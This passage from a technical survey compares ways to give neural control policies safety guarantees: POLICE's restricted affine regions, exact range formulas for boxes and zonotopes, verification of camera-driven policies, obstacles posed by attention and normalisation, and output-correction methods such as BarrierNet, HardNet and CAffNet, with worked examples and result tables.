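POLICE passes every vertex of the restricted region through the network, and a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ vertices. *POLICEd RL* lists this growth as a limitation. The growth affects even policies that read a short learned summary of an image instead of the pixels. For example, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares summaries of 20 and 192 numbers for safety filters, programs that override dangerous actions.

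A simplex has only n + 1 vertices, and Balestriero and LeCun used simplices when they timed POLICE with up to 3,072 inputs. An engineer could enclose the box in a simplex and make the network affine on the simplex instead. For example, the simplex x ≥ 0, x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ n contains the unit cube, where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. This simplex has volume nⁿ/n!, the smallest possible for a simplex that contains the cube.

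| Inputs | Example | Vertices of the box | Vertices of the simplex | Simplex volume ÷ box volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Pendulum | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| 10 | Robot arm | 1,024 | 11 | 2,756 |
| 20 | Short image summary | 1,048,576 | 21 | 43 million |
| 192 | Longer image summary | 6 × 10⁵⁷ | 193 | 7 × 10⁸¹ |
| 784 | 28 × 28 image | 10²³⁶ | 785 | 4 × 10³³⁸ |

The extra volume matters because POLICE has to remove every kink from it. Suppose one unit in a ten-input network computes z = x₁ − 0.5. On the cube, a shift of 0.5 in either direction is enough. But ten of the simplex's eleven vertices have x₁ = 0 and the last has x₁ = 10, so the majority vote is "off" and the shift is −9.5. This moves the kink to x₁ = 10, nine cube-widths beyond the region the engineer cared about.

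### Finding each unit's range without the corners

For a box, POLICE doesn't need the vertices at all. Let m be the centre of the box and ρᵢ half its width in coordinate i. A first-layer unit computes

z = a·x + c = (a·m + c) + a₁(x₁ − m₁) + … + aₙ(xₙ − mₙ).

In a box the coordinates vary independently, so each term aᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ) can take any value from −|aᵢ|ρᵢ to |aᵢ|ρᵢ whatever the others do. The range of z is therefore exactly

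a·m + c ± (|a₁|ρ₁ + … + |aₙ|ρₙ).

The program can then shift the bias just far enough to bring the whole range to one side of zero. POLICE would compute the same shift from all 2ⁿ vertices.

The sign of z at the centre can also replace the majority vote. The values of z at any two opposite corners average to its value at the centre, so if z is positive at the centre, it is positive at half or more of the corners. The sign at the centre therefore agrees with the vote except in ties, and it always gives the smaller shift.

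After the shifts, every output of the first layer is affine on the box, so the whole layer computes Ax + k for some matrix A and vector k. A unit in the next layer with weights w and bias b then computes

w·(Ax + k) + b = (wA)·x + (w·k + b).

This is again affine in x, and the same formula gives its exact range. The program repeats this up to the last layer. Updating A and k takes about as much work as passing n + 1 points through the network, so a box takes no more computation than a simplex. For a 784-pixel image, the program handles 785 columns of numbers instead of 10²³⁶ corners.

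The two-unit cart policy provides a small test. The rectangle with p from 3 to 4 and v from 1 to 2 has centre (3.5, 1.5) and half-widths of 0.5. The first unit, with z = v − 1, has the range 0.5 ± 0.5. The second, with z = p + v − 3, has the range 2 ± 1. Both are on, so h₁ = v − 1 and h₂ = p + v − 3. Now add a unit in a second layer with z = h₂ − h₁ − 1.4. Substituting gives z = p − 3.4, which has the range 0.1 ± 0.5, or −0.4 to 0.6. A shift of 0.4 sets this unit to "on".

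For a single affine map, the formula is ordinary interval arithmetic, which Liu and colleagues describe in their survey. But they apply it one layer at a time, which discards the connection between h₁ and h₂. In the example, h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 1 and 3, so the layer-by-layer range of z is −1.4 to 1.6. Shifting z by 1.4 would still make the unit stable, but it would move the kink much farther than necessary.

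Existing verifiers avoid this loss. Methods that propagate linear bounds are exact at affine layers, so they give the exact range of a network without unstable neurons (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*). No published version of POLICE appears to use the box formula during training, and Ataei and colleagues also describe their regions by vertices.

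For polytopes other than boxes, two linear programs per unit can find the largest and smallest values of its affine sum from the inequalities that define the polytope. The number of programs doesn't depend on the number of vertices, so the growth in vertices is a limitation of the published algorithms, not of affine regions.

### What black-box dynamics still require

The box formula can also replace the vertices in the safety test, provided the engineer has fitted an affine model of the dynamics. With an affine policy, the model's drift towards the constraint is g·s + k for some vector g and number k. The drift is safe throughout a box-shaped buffer if

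g·m + k + (|g₁|ρ₁ + … + |gₙ|ρₙ) ≤ −ε,

where ε bounds the model's error.

The version of the test that needs no model is harder to rescue, because it simulates one step from every vertex. A cheaper version is possible at the price of a larger margin. Let F be the true drift under the policy. Measure F at the centre of the box and at the centres of its 2n faces, and write Δᵢ for the difference between the two faces across coordinate i. The buffer is safe if

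F(m) + ½(|Δ₁| + … + |Δₙ|) ≤ −(n + 2)ε.

Each measurement can differ from the affine model by ε, so the model's drift at the centre may be ε higher than measured, and each of the n other terms may be ε larger. The margin needs one more ε to cover the difference between the model and the true system. With ten state variables, 21 simulations are enough instead of 1,024, but the required margin grows from 2ε to 12ε.

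Both versions still need a valid ε, and the number of grid samples needed to prove that ε is valid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Choosing the samples more cleverly would not help, because the dynamics could have a bump in any small ball that contains no sample. Engineers need extra knowledge, such as equations for the dynamics or a proof that the drift depends on only a few variables.

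### One affine function over many dimensions

Even a known system becomes harder to approximate as the number of variables grows, because the errors from each variable's curvature add up. If the drift curves equally in every variable, with second derivative κ, and the buffer is a box with sides of width w, the best affine model has a worst error of

ε = κnw²/16.

Going from 4 variables to 784 multiplies this by 196. To keep ε unchanged, the engineer would have to make every side of the box 14 times shorter.

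The policy has the same problem. If the restricted region includes every possible 784-pixel image, POLICE turns the whole network into a single affine function of the pixels, and its hidden layers add no expressive power. Many small regions with different affine functions would fit better, but the number of small boxes needed to cover a large volume grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ataei and colleagues tested their multi-region method only on networks with one or two inputs.

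This obstacle depends on the task. Ten thousand inputs are not a problem if the best action is close to affine in all of them or depends on only a few combinations of them. Pixels are a bad case because the meaning of a pixel depends on its neighbours.

### A pedestrian is not a polytope

A polytope is convex, so if it contains two images, it also contains their average. For example, the negative of a photograph of a pedestrian in a dark coat against a pale wall could pass for a photograph of a pedestrian in a pale coat against a dark wall. The average of the two is a uniform grey image, so a policy that must brake throughout a polytope containing both must also brake for the grey image.

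Small polytopes around individual photographs don't have this problem. Image-recognition benchmarks use boxes in which each pixel's brightness may change by a few levels. But a guarantee for one box doesn't cover the next photograph, in which a pedestrian has taken a step. A faster algorithm won't help, because the set of images that show a nearby pedestrian isn't a polytope.

The usual way round this is to define danger in terms of the physical state, where "closer than 5 metres" is a single inequality. The difficulty is then to connect states to images. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, point out that no formula does this for a real camera. They train a network to draw the image from the state, put it in place of the camera, and verify the closed loop of renderer, policy and dynamics. (The image-based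 taxiing benchmark works on the same principle.)

They tested this on a simulated braking car and three standard control tasks, using greyscale images of 96 × 96 pixels. The hardest task was a cart-pole with four state variables. Their method splits the set of starting states along the variable that most changes the policy's actions. This reduced the undecided share of starting states from 21.88% to 8.18% within a fixed time budget. But their renderer draws only one image for each state, so the result doesn't cover changes in lighting or weather.

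Akinwande and colleagues give the renderer extra inputs for such conditions, each with a physical range. Their main test is a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, using a 32 × 32 camera image and its own speed. They divide the starting distances and speeds into a grid of 10,000 cells:

| Images and renderer | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, renderer from earlier work | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
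| Colour, their own renderer | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The procedure had not yet reached 1,822 of the undecided colour cells, and the authors estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. Many cells are unsafe, mostly because the car could not stop in time under any policy. At full braking it decelerates at about 7.9 m/s², and nearly a third of the starting states leave it too little distance to stop at that rate.

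These are among the most advanced closed-loop results for camera-driven policies, but they are limited to tiny images and two state variables. The guarantee also covers only images the renderer can produce. Akinwande and colleagues measure how closely these images match simulated camera frames, but there is no proof that the renderer's images match a camera's.

Neither group restricts the policy. A restriction could be added in principle, though nobody appears to have tried it. A verifier can bound every pixel that the renderer produces for a set of states. These bounds form a box, and the box formula would make the policy affine on it. But when an obstacle's edge moves across the image, many pixels change between dark and bright, so the box would contain a huge number of images that never occur. A single affine function would have to give a safe action for all of these too.

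### Restricting only the part that chooses the action

Many camera-driven policies have an encoder that turns the image into a short summary and a small head that turns the summary into an action. An engineer could apply POLICE to the head alone, in a chosen polytope of summaries. The encoder could then have any architecture, and the head would have perhaps 20 inputs instead of thousands.

The resulting guarantee is that the action meets the condition whenever the summary lies in the polytope. Extending it to pedestrians requires the encoder to map every image of a nearby pedestrian into that polytope. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, the summary falls outside the polytope, where the head's action is unconstrained. Closed-loop safety also requires the summary to respond predictably to the robot's actions, with a known ε for its motion. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable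 Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) notes more generally that a guarantee for a summary's learned dynamics is not immediately useful, because those dynamics are an artificial construct and the real system may behave differently.

An experiment in *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) comes close to testing an affine head. Its encoders compress the four state variables of a cart-pole into two numbers, and the policy is a linear function of those two. Some encoders were also trained to let a linear function of the two numbers recover the cart's position. This is useful for a restricted region because a limit on the cart's position then becomes a linear limit on the two numbers.

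A barrier condition on the learned model held at every state visited in the tests for all 30 encoders trained with the extra goal. The condition failed for 14 of the 29 usable encoders trained without it. However, the paper's error estimates all come from samples, and it presents the example as an illustration rather than a certification procedure. The encoders also received the exact state rather than an image.

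If sensor error means a robot knows its state only approximately, it should check every summary that the possible states could produce. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, represent the possible states as a zonotope, which is a centre plus independent multiples of several fixed vectors, and pass the whole set through the encoder. The check found the system safe in 48.5% of evaluations when it covered only the most likely state, and in 44.4% when it covered the whole set. Wu and colleagues describe the 4.1-percentage-point difference as false certificates, although some of it may arise because the computed set is larger than the true one.

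An affine head would make this check very cheap. If the summaries are m + t₁g₁ + … + t_k g_k with every tⱼ between −1 and 1, the exact range of an affine output a·z + c is

a·m + c ± (|a·g₁| + … + |a·g_k|).

A box is the special case in which each vector gⱼ points along one axis.

With real images as input, the evidence is only empirical. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested a learned safety policy from 250 starting states that an exact controller could keep safe. The image-based policy succeeded from 240 of them, and a learned policy with access to the true state succeeded from 246. The summary evidently kept most of the information needed for safety, but a policy that fails from ten of 250 states falls far short of enforcing a hard constraint.

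### Assuming nothing about the encoder

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) avoids having to trust the encoder by giving the head its own simple sensors, such as laser distance measurements or the robot's position. The head also receives a context vector from a large model that interprets images and instructions. Every number in this vector lies between −1 and 1, and the safety property must hold for all possible context vectors, so the proof remains valid even if the large model misreads the scene completely.

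Their heads have two layers of 32 units. The indoor navigation task uses 11 laser distances, and in one version the context is 16 numbers from SmolVLA, an off-the-shelf model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. The largest head, for outdoor navigation, has 3 position inputs and 128 context inputs. Corsi and colleagues use a program to search for boxes of inputs where the head is safe, rather than making the head affine. The program gives a probabilistic limit on how much of the boxes' volume could be unsafe. Outside those boxes, a second program checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. With this protection, the robots had no violations in any simulated environment, and the indoor policy also ran on a physical robot without retraining.

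An affine restriction would suit this design. Inside a restricted region, the head's action would be

u = Ds + Kz + e,

where s holds the sensor readings and z the context. The worst possible context changes each action by the sum of the absolute values in the matching row of K. With 16 context numbers and weights of 0.05, this is 0.8. If the robot must brake by at least 1 m/s² near an obstacle, the sensor part alone has to brake by 1.8 m/s², and the large model can vary the braking between 1 and 2.6. The box formula would check this with 27 inputs as easily as with 131.

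Some dangers are easy to describe with the sensor readings. "An obstacle is within half a metre straight ahead" limits a single laser reading, so the region is a box. "An obstacle is within half a metre in any direction" is harder to describe because it needs 11 boxes, one for each reading. A single convex region covering all 11 dangers would include states with nothing nearby. For example, if the sensor's maximum range is 3 metres, the region would contain 11 states in which a different reading is 0.5 metres and the rest are 3. Because it is convex, it would also contain their average, in which every reading is about 2.8 metres.

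The policy also cannot have a different affine function in each of the 11 boxes while the boxes overlap, because two affine functions that agree on an overlap with nonzero volume are equal everywhere. The engineer would have to cut the dangerous states into non-overlapping pieces with narrow gaps between them, as Ataei and colleagues do for non-convex shapes.

A requirement that depends on what the obstacle is, such as keeping farther from people than from walls, cannot be stated in terms of laser distances. It would need a sensor that recognizes people, and the guarantee would then depend on that sensor as it would on an encoder.

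### Attention, normalisation and smooth units

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many vision systems, contain several operations without the straight pieces that POLICE needs.

The most important is attention. A transformer represents each word fragment or image patch as a vector, called a token. For each token, attention scores all the tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. The scores are products of two quantities that both depend on the input, and the weights involve exponentials of the scores. Suppose there are two tokens, each a single number, with values x and 0. In the simplest case the scores for the first token are x² and 0, and its output is

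x / (1 + e^(−x²)).

At x = 0, 1 and 2 this gives 0, 0.73 and 1.96. An affine function would give 0.98 in the middle.

A large enough bias moves a ReLU's input onto a straight part of its graph, but attention has no such part. Attention is close to affine when one score is far above the others. If the gap is 20, each of the other tokens has a weight of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the output is almost exactly the vector of the highest-scoring token. A network might therefore be nearly affine in a region where the same token's score stays far above the rest. To guarantee this, a training algorithm would have to bound the scores over the whole region. The scores are quadratic in the input, so their values at the region's corners do not bound them in between.

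Layer normalisation is another problem. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the values leaves the output unchanged. An affine function with this property on a region must be constant there, so layer normalisation cannot be affine on a region and still pass on varying information. Batch normalisation is easier because it uses fixed averages after training, which makes it an affine map. Akinwande and colleagues chose it for their renderer for this reason.

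Smooth activations such as GELU, which many transformers use in place of ReLU, are the least serious obstacle. Like softplus, GELU is nearly linear except near zero, and it differs from ReLU by less than 0.000002 when its input is above 5 or below −5.

General verifiers do accept all these operations, because they need only bounds and not exact affine pieces. Kaulen and colleagues list transformers among the architectures that α,β-CROWN and PyRAT support, although PyRAT's developers claim completeness only for ReLU networks. The bounds are looser for attention, and Akinwande and colleagues measured what this costs. They tried three networks for reading the distance from the colour image, and gave the verifier about 10 GPU-hours for each:

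| Network that reads the distance | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 |
| Large, with attention | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.166 |

Of two networks with nearly equal size and accuracy, the verifier could prove fewer than half as many cells for the one with attention. The large network was more than twice as accurate but by far the hardest to verify, so an engineer who chooses the network that is easiest to check may end up with a less accurate sensor.

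### Large robot models and language models

As of early December 2026, no published work appears to have made a network affine in a chosen region for a camera-driven policy, a large robot model or a language model. Exact checks of such models from input to output also seem to be missing. Corsi and colleagues say that large models that turn images and instructions into actions are far beyond current verification tools, which is why they verify only the small head.

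A language model presents all the obstacles at once. A prompt of 100 tokens, with 4,096 numbers each, is a point in a space of 409,600 dimensions. Only a finite set of points in that space corresponds to text, so a polytope around a dangerous request consists almost entirely of points that nobody can type. A paraphrase of the same request may lie far outside the polytope. The model also produces its answer one token at a time and reads each token back in, so a guarantee for a whole answer would have to cover a long closed loop through attention layers.

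A small affine head on a language model is easy to build, and engineers often build one when they train a linear classifier to recognize dangerous requests from the model's internal state. Such a classifier is affine everywhere without POLICE, and the formula above gives its output on any box of internal states. But the rest of the model determines whether a dangerous request produces a state in that box, and no affine guarantee applies there.

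## Choosing between a restricted region and other sources of guarantees

Guarantees can also come from methods that don't restrict the policy's shape. A final layer can change an unsafe action proposed by any kind of network before it reaches the motors. Other methods build each action out of safe ones, or train the controller together with a proof that it is stable. None of these methods requires the policy to be affine near a constraint, but they all need a model of the dynamics.

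### From a safe set to a limit on the action

Most of these methods assume dynamics of the form ṡ = f(s) + g(s)u, in which the action enters linearly. Let B be a barrier function, which is at least zero only at safe states. The barrier condition, (rate of change of B) + αB ≥ 0, then becomes

a(s)·u ≤ b(s), with a = −∇B·g and b = ∇B·f + αB,

where ∇B is the gradient of B. Once the controller has measured the state, a and b are plain numbers, so the limit on the action is affine however strongly the dynamics curve.

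Take a vehicle at position (p, q) whose action is its velocity (u₁, u₂). It must not cross a diagonal wall along p + q = 4, so B = 4 − p − q. With α = 1 the limit is u₁ + u₂ ≤ 4 − p − q, and at the position (2.5, 0.5) the right side is 1. If the network proposes (2, 1), the sum is 3, which is 2 too high. The closest allowed action is

u − a·max(a·u − b, 0)/‖a‖² = (2, 1) − (1, 1)·2/2 = (1, 0).

The vehicle still approaches the wall, but only as fast as the limit allows. Its motion along the wall, u₁ − u₂, is 1 before and after the correction.

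The barrier limit is less strict than the vertex test for a buffer. For the cart whose target lay beyond the line, the best action in the last metre is 4 − p, which fails the vertex test but satisfies the barrier limit with equality at α = 1.

### Solving an optimization problem at every step

With several limits, no simple formula gives the closest allowed action in every case. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, therefore end the network with a layer that solves a quadratic program. It minimizes

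½uᵀHu + Fᵀu

subject to all the barrier limits and the motors' limits. The earlier layers supply F and can also supply H. If H is the identity matrix and F is minus the proposed action, the solution is the closest allowed action. Gradients pass through the solution, so the network trains with the correction in place.

The earlier layers also set how cautious the limits are. For the accelerating cart, B = 4 − p does not respond to the motor immediately, so the method applies the barrier condition twice. It defines ψ = k₁(4 − p) − v and requires (rate of change of ψ) + k₂ψ ≥ 0, which gives

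u ≤ k₁k₂(4 − p) − (k₁ + k₂)v.

The network sets the positive factors k₁ and k₂. If both are 1, the safe set is bounded by v = 4 − p, the same sloping edge as in the earlier triangular buffer. On that edge the barrier limit is u ≤ −v, which is the buffer's dissipation condition, and below the edge the limit is looser.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if the factors vary smoothly enough with the network's input. In their experiments with inertia, they depart from the proof by setting the rate of change of k₁ to zero, although k₁ varies along the path. Suppose the cart is at p = 3 and moving at 0.8 m/s. If k₁ falls from 1 to 0.5, ψ falls from 0.2 to −0.3, and the state is outside the set the proof requires.

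The tests covered merging traffic, a wheeled robot with four state variables, and a robot with six state variables moving in three dimensions. In the traffic task, the layer computed each action in under 0.01 seconds, while an optimal controller took 30 seconds to find a solution. Some merging vehicles came slightly closer together than the rule allowed, because the layer enforces its limits only when it computes an action. For the vehicle near the diagonal wall, holding the fastest allowed approach speed for a time δt multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − αδt, so steps are safe if αδt is at most 1, but more complex dynamics need their own analysis.

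In another test, Xiao and colleagues trained the wheeled robot with an obstacle of radius 6 metres and then enlarged the obstacle. With BarrierNet, the robot still avoided it. With an ordinary network, the robot followed the same path as before and hit it. A restricted region is fixed in the weights, so a larger obstacle would require retraining. BarrierNet also fixes the number of constraints before training, but their positions and sizes can change afterwards.

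### Correcting the action with a formula

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, replace the quadratic program with a formula. For limits l ≤ Au ≤ h, where A, l and h may depend on the state, the corrected action is

u + A⁺[max(l − Au, 0) − max(Au − h, 0)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

The formula moves each violated quantity exactly to its limit and leaves the others unchanged, but the result is not always the closest allowed action. The rows of A must be independent, so there can be no more rows than action components. A vehicle with two motors can have at most two rows, and if the motors' own limits use both, no row is left for a wall constraint.

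The correction does not reduce what a large network can represent. If a target policy obeys the limits and the uncorrected network is within η of it, the corrected network is within Kη, where K is the largest value of 1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖ over the states. Min and Azizan use this bound to prove that corrected networks can approximate any continuous policy that obeys the limits. K is large when two limits are nearly parallel, so the uncorrected network may then have to be very accurate.

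They tested HardNet on a wheeled robot that had to avoid two elliptical obstacles. The robot had five state variables and two actions. The obstacle constraints took up both rows, and they put no limits on the robot's accelerations. The violations below are totals along a trajectory, and the times are for the whole test set.

| Controller | Cost | Largest violation | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 422 | 157.6 | 0.23 |
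| Network trained with a penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 0.22 |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.71 |
| Quadratic program on a fixed controller | 948 | 0 | 579 |

HardNet's cost was 8% higher than that of the penalized network, but it had no violations, whereas the penalized network did. The quadratic program was correcting a fixed controller designed without considering the obstacles, so its high cost isn't evidence against exact projection. A network trained through a quadratic program, as in BarrierNet, would have been a closer comparison.

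Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, remove the restriction on the number of limits. Their layer takes each group γ of limits that is no larger than the number of action components, and finds an action that meets the whole group with equality:

û − A_γ⁺(A_γû − b_γ) + (I − A_γ⁺A_γ)w.

Here û is the proposed action, and w is a second network output that moves the result along the surface where the group's limits hold. The layer discards candidates that break any other limit and picks the remaining candidate closest to û.

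Suppose each motor of the vehicle near the diagonal wall can deliver at most 0.8 m/s in either direction. The earlier correction, (1, 0), is then impossible. With w = 0, the closest allowed action is (0.8, 0.2), which comes from the group containing the wall and the first motor's upper limit. There are five limits, so the layer considers 5 single limits and 10 pairs. With m limits and many action components, the number of groups can reach 2ᵐ − 1.

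The control test used a wheeled robot with three state variables and two actions, three obstacles, and limits on its position and motors. CAffNet had no violations. HardNet broke 2.6% of the constraints, but its guarantee did not cover this test, which had more limits than the guarantee allows. On the control objective, where lower is better, CAffNet scored 862,000 and HardNet 451,000, but HardNet's robot got its lower score by driving through obstacles. The test runs took 1.56 seconds with CAffNet, 1.16 with HardNet and 0.04 with an ordinary network. When Zhao and colleagues added the correction only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal, so it helps to train with the correction in place.

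*Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, uses only single limits and groups of the largest size. With three or more actions, this skips the sizes in between. It saves nothing with two actions, because there are no sizes in between to skip. The controller also learns how cautious the barrier limit should be, as in BarrierNet. On a point vehicle with two state variables, all the methods below met every constraint. The cost is the average squared difference from a simple controller that ignores the obstacles.

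| Method | Cost | Time for the test set (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic program, poorly tuned | 1,095 | 14.5 |
| Quadratic program, well tuned | 379 | 13.6 |
| CAffNet, either version | 226 | 11.3 |

CAffNet's cost varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 95. CAffNet was only 17% faster than the well-tuned quadratic program, whereas HardNet was about 200 times faster than the quadratic program in its own test. The speed advantage evidently depends on the solver and its implementation, so an engineer should time both the network and the solver on the intended hardware. In the largest test, an aircraft model with seven state variables and three actions had to stay out of forbidden airspace. Both versions of CAffNet met every constraint, and the lighter one ran faster.

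CAffNet's action can jump when a different candidate becomes the closest. Zhao and colleagues prove that a system that starts in the safe set still stays there, provided the barrier function is valid. At a jump, the system may follow a weighted average of the actions on either side, which satisfies the same affine limit because each of those actions does.

### Building the action from safe ones

Vertex Networks, by Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Control-Affine Systems with Vertex Networks*, avoid corrections altogether. At each step the program finds the polytope of allowed actions that keep the next state in the safe set, and lists its vertices V₁, …, V_N. The network outputs only weights:

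u = λ₁V₁ + … + λ_NV_N, with every λᵢ > 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1.

Suppose a cart at p = 3.5 moves by u in one step, has a motor limit of 1.5, and must not cross a line at p = 4. The vertices of its safe action set are −1.5 and 0.5, and weighting them by 0.25 and 0.75 gives u = 0. Any nonnegative weights that sum to 1 give a safe action, so the policy can explore freely during training.

Looking one step ahead is not always enough. In the paper's pendulum task, the angle must stay within 1 radian, the torque limit is 15, and a step lasts 0.05 seconds. A pendulum at 0.95 radians that is falling at 4 rad/s will be at about 1.07 radians after the next step, even at full torque. No action is safe in that state, so the program chooses the allowed action that brings the next state closest to the safe set.

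The largest test was a hovercraft with six state variables and two fans, whose set of safe actions never had more than five vertices. The hovercraft never exceeded its tilt limit, but it could not reach its target when the limit was 0.01 radians. Zheng and colleagues leave high-dimensional systems to future work because finding the vertices of an intersection of polytopes takes a lot of computation in general.

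Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, address both problems. Before training, they compute a polytope of states that a linear policy u = Kx can never leave, whatever disturbances occur within a known bound. A safe action therefore always exists inside it. If the inequalities Fᵢ·w ≤ gᵢ describe the safe departures w from Kx, the action is

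u = Kx + v·‖v‖/γ(v), with γ(v) = the largest value of Fᵢ·v/gᵢ.

The network's output v lies in a cube, and ‖v‖ is the largest absolute value among its components. If the safe departures run from −2 to 0.5, then v = 0.8 becomes 0.4 and v = −0.8 becomes −1.6. The formula rescales the cube to fill the safe set without using the safe set's vertices.

Tabas and Zhang tested this on a simulated power grid with six state variables and three controllable sources. The generators' angles stayed within the 0.1-radian limit throughout training, and the learned policy cost less than the linear one. The method requires a linear model and treats any nonlinearity as part of the bounded disturbance, much as the buffer theorem does with ε.

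### Training a controller with a stability certificate

A Lyapunov function V can also give a safety guarantee. If V falls at every step within a region, and the set where V ≤ c fits inside that region, a trajectory that starts in the set can never leave it. The trajectory is therefore safe if the set contains no unsafe states.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train V and the controller π together. V must be positive everywhere except at the target, and the best of their designs ensures this by its structure:

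V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖².

The network G scales every distance by a factor between μ and ν, so V(x) lies between μ²‖x‖²/2 and ν²‖x‖²/2. The only condition left to check is that V decreases at each step, i.e. V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x).

The check divides the region into boxes and encloses the dynamics in each box between affine bounds. It then solves a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron whose input z lies between l and r, the program writes the output h as

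h = z + s, 0 ≤ h ≤ r·t, 0 ≤ s ≤ −l·(1 − t), with t equal to 0 or 1.

When t = 1, s must be zero and the neuron outputs z; when t = 0, it outputs zero. If the policy were affine in a box, its neurons would not need these variables there, but the neurons in V still would.

The tests used a pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path, each with two state variables and one action. Areas in the table are those of the certified set in the plane of the two state variables, averaged over five training runs. The second number comes from extending the check beyond the training region without retraining.

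| System | Lyapunov function | Area | Extended area | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Structured network | 132 | 821 | 259 |
| Pendulum | Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 159 |
| Path following | Structured network | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 |
| Path following | Quadratic | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 |

All these runs passed the check. The structured network certified more than twice the area on the pendulum, but a plain quadratic function did better on the extended path-following region and took half the time. The pendulum is an easy system, since its motor can deliver about eight times the torque needed to hold it horizontal. The check leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target, so it does not prove that the system settles exactly there. At run time the controller is an ordinary network with 177 parameters.

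### The methods side by side

| Method | Dynamics needed | Work at each step | Constraints allowed | Approximation power | Closed loop | Largest system shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted region | Samples and a bound ε | None beyond the network | One affine constraint per buffer | Affine inside; any continuous policy outside (proof sketch above) | Safe if the vertices pass, ε is valid and the state stays in the modelled set | 10 states, 7 actions, but the theorem does not cover it |
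| BarrierNet | Equations, linear in the action | Quadratic program | Any number, fixed before training | No theorem | Safe in continuous time with valid barrier functions | 6 states, 3 actions |
| HardNet | Same | Formula | One two-sided limit per action component | Any continuous policy that obeys the limits | No theorem of its own; relies on a valid barrier function | 5 states, 2 actions |
| CAffNet | Same | Formula for each group of limits | Any number | Same as HardNet | Safe with a valid barrier function, even if actions jump | 7 states, 3 actions |
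| Vertex Networks | Same | Finding the vertices | Polytopes with few vertices | No theorem | Next state safe whenever a safe action exists | 6 states, 2 actions |
| Tabas and Zhang | Linear model with bounded disturbances | Formula | Polytopes | Any safe policy | Never leaves the precomputed polytope | 6 states, 3 actions |
| Structured Lyapunov | Equations | None beyond the network | Unsafe states must lie outside the certified set | No theorem | Never leaves the certified set, up to the gap near the target | 2 states, 1 action |

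None of the systems is large, and all the results come from simulation.

### Equations or samples

Output correction is more flexible than a restricted region. The limits can differ at every state, follow curved obstacles and change after training, and the policy can take any form. The guarantee also applies from the first training step, whereas a restricted policy has no guarantee until it passes its vertex test.

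In return, the engineer has to supply a valid safe set. Suppose the accelerating cart can brake at no more than 6 m/s², and someone sets k₁ = k₂ = 10. At p = 3.8 and 2 m/s, the cart is on the edge of the supposedly safe set, where the limit requires braking at 20 m/s². No available action satisfies the limit, and the cart will cross the line. Every correction method above relies on such an action always existing. General verifiers can check a proposed barrier function, but the slowest such check described earlier took 36 minutes for a system with only four state variables.

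The restricted-region approach needs no barrier function when the constraint is a single fixed line and the action affects the drift directly, and its measurements can come from a simulator. Its main weaknesses are that it uses only one region and relies on an estimate of ε.

The difference in what the two approaches need to know is smaller than it looks. Estimating ε already involves fitting an affine model with matrices A and B and a vector c. The same model could drive a correction layer that enforces

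CBu ≤ −ε − C(As + c)

at every state in the buffer. The true drift would then be at most zero there, by the last step of the buffer theorem's proof. For the boat in the unknown current, the layer would simply cap u at −0.5. The policy would not have to be affine, and the guarantee would depend on the same ε. The drawbacks are that the action could jump at the edge of the buffer and that the layer has to run at every step.

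Nobody appears to have tried this. The HardNet and CAffNet papers list POLICE in their comparisons but don't test it. We can't infer much from PPO-Barrier's scores on the robot arm about how a correction layer with a valid barrier function would perform, because PPO-Barrier had to learn its barrier function.

If reliable equations and a valid barrier function are available, output correction is the better starting point. HardNet is enough if the limits are independent and there are no more of them than action components. Otherwise, the options are CAffNet and a quadratic program. A Lyapunov function suits the task of holding a small, known system near a target, and a quadratic one is worth trying first.

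A restricted region makes the most sense when engineers can only simulate or measure the system, there is one fixed constraint, and the controller has to remain an ordinary, continuous network. An outside inspector could then repeat the vertex test using the weights, the simulator and the claimed ε, without trusting any correction code.
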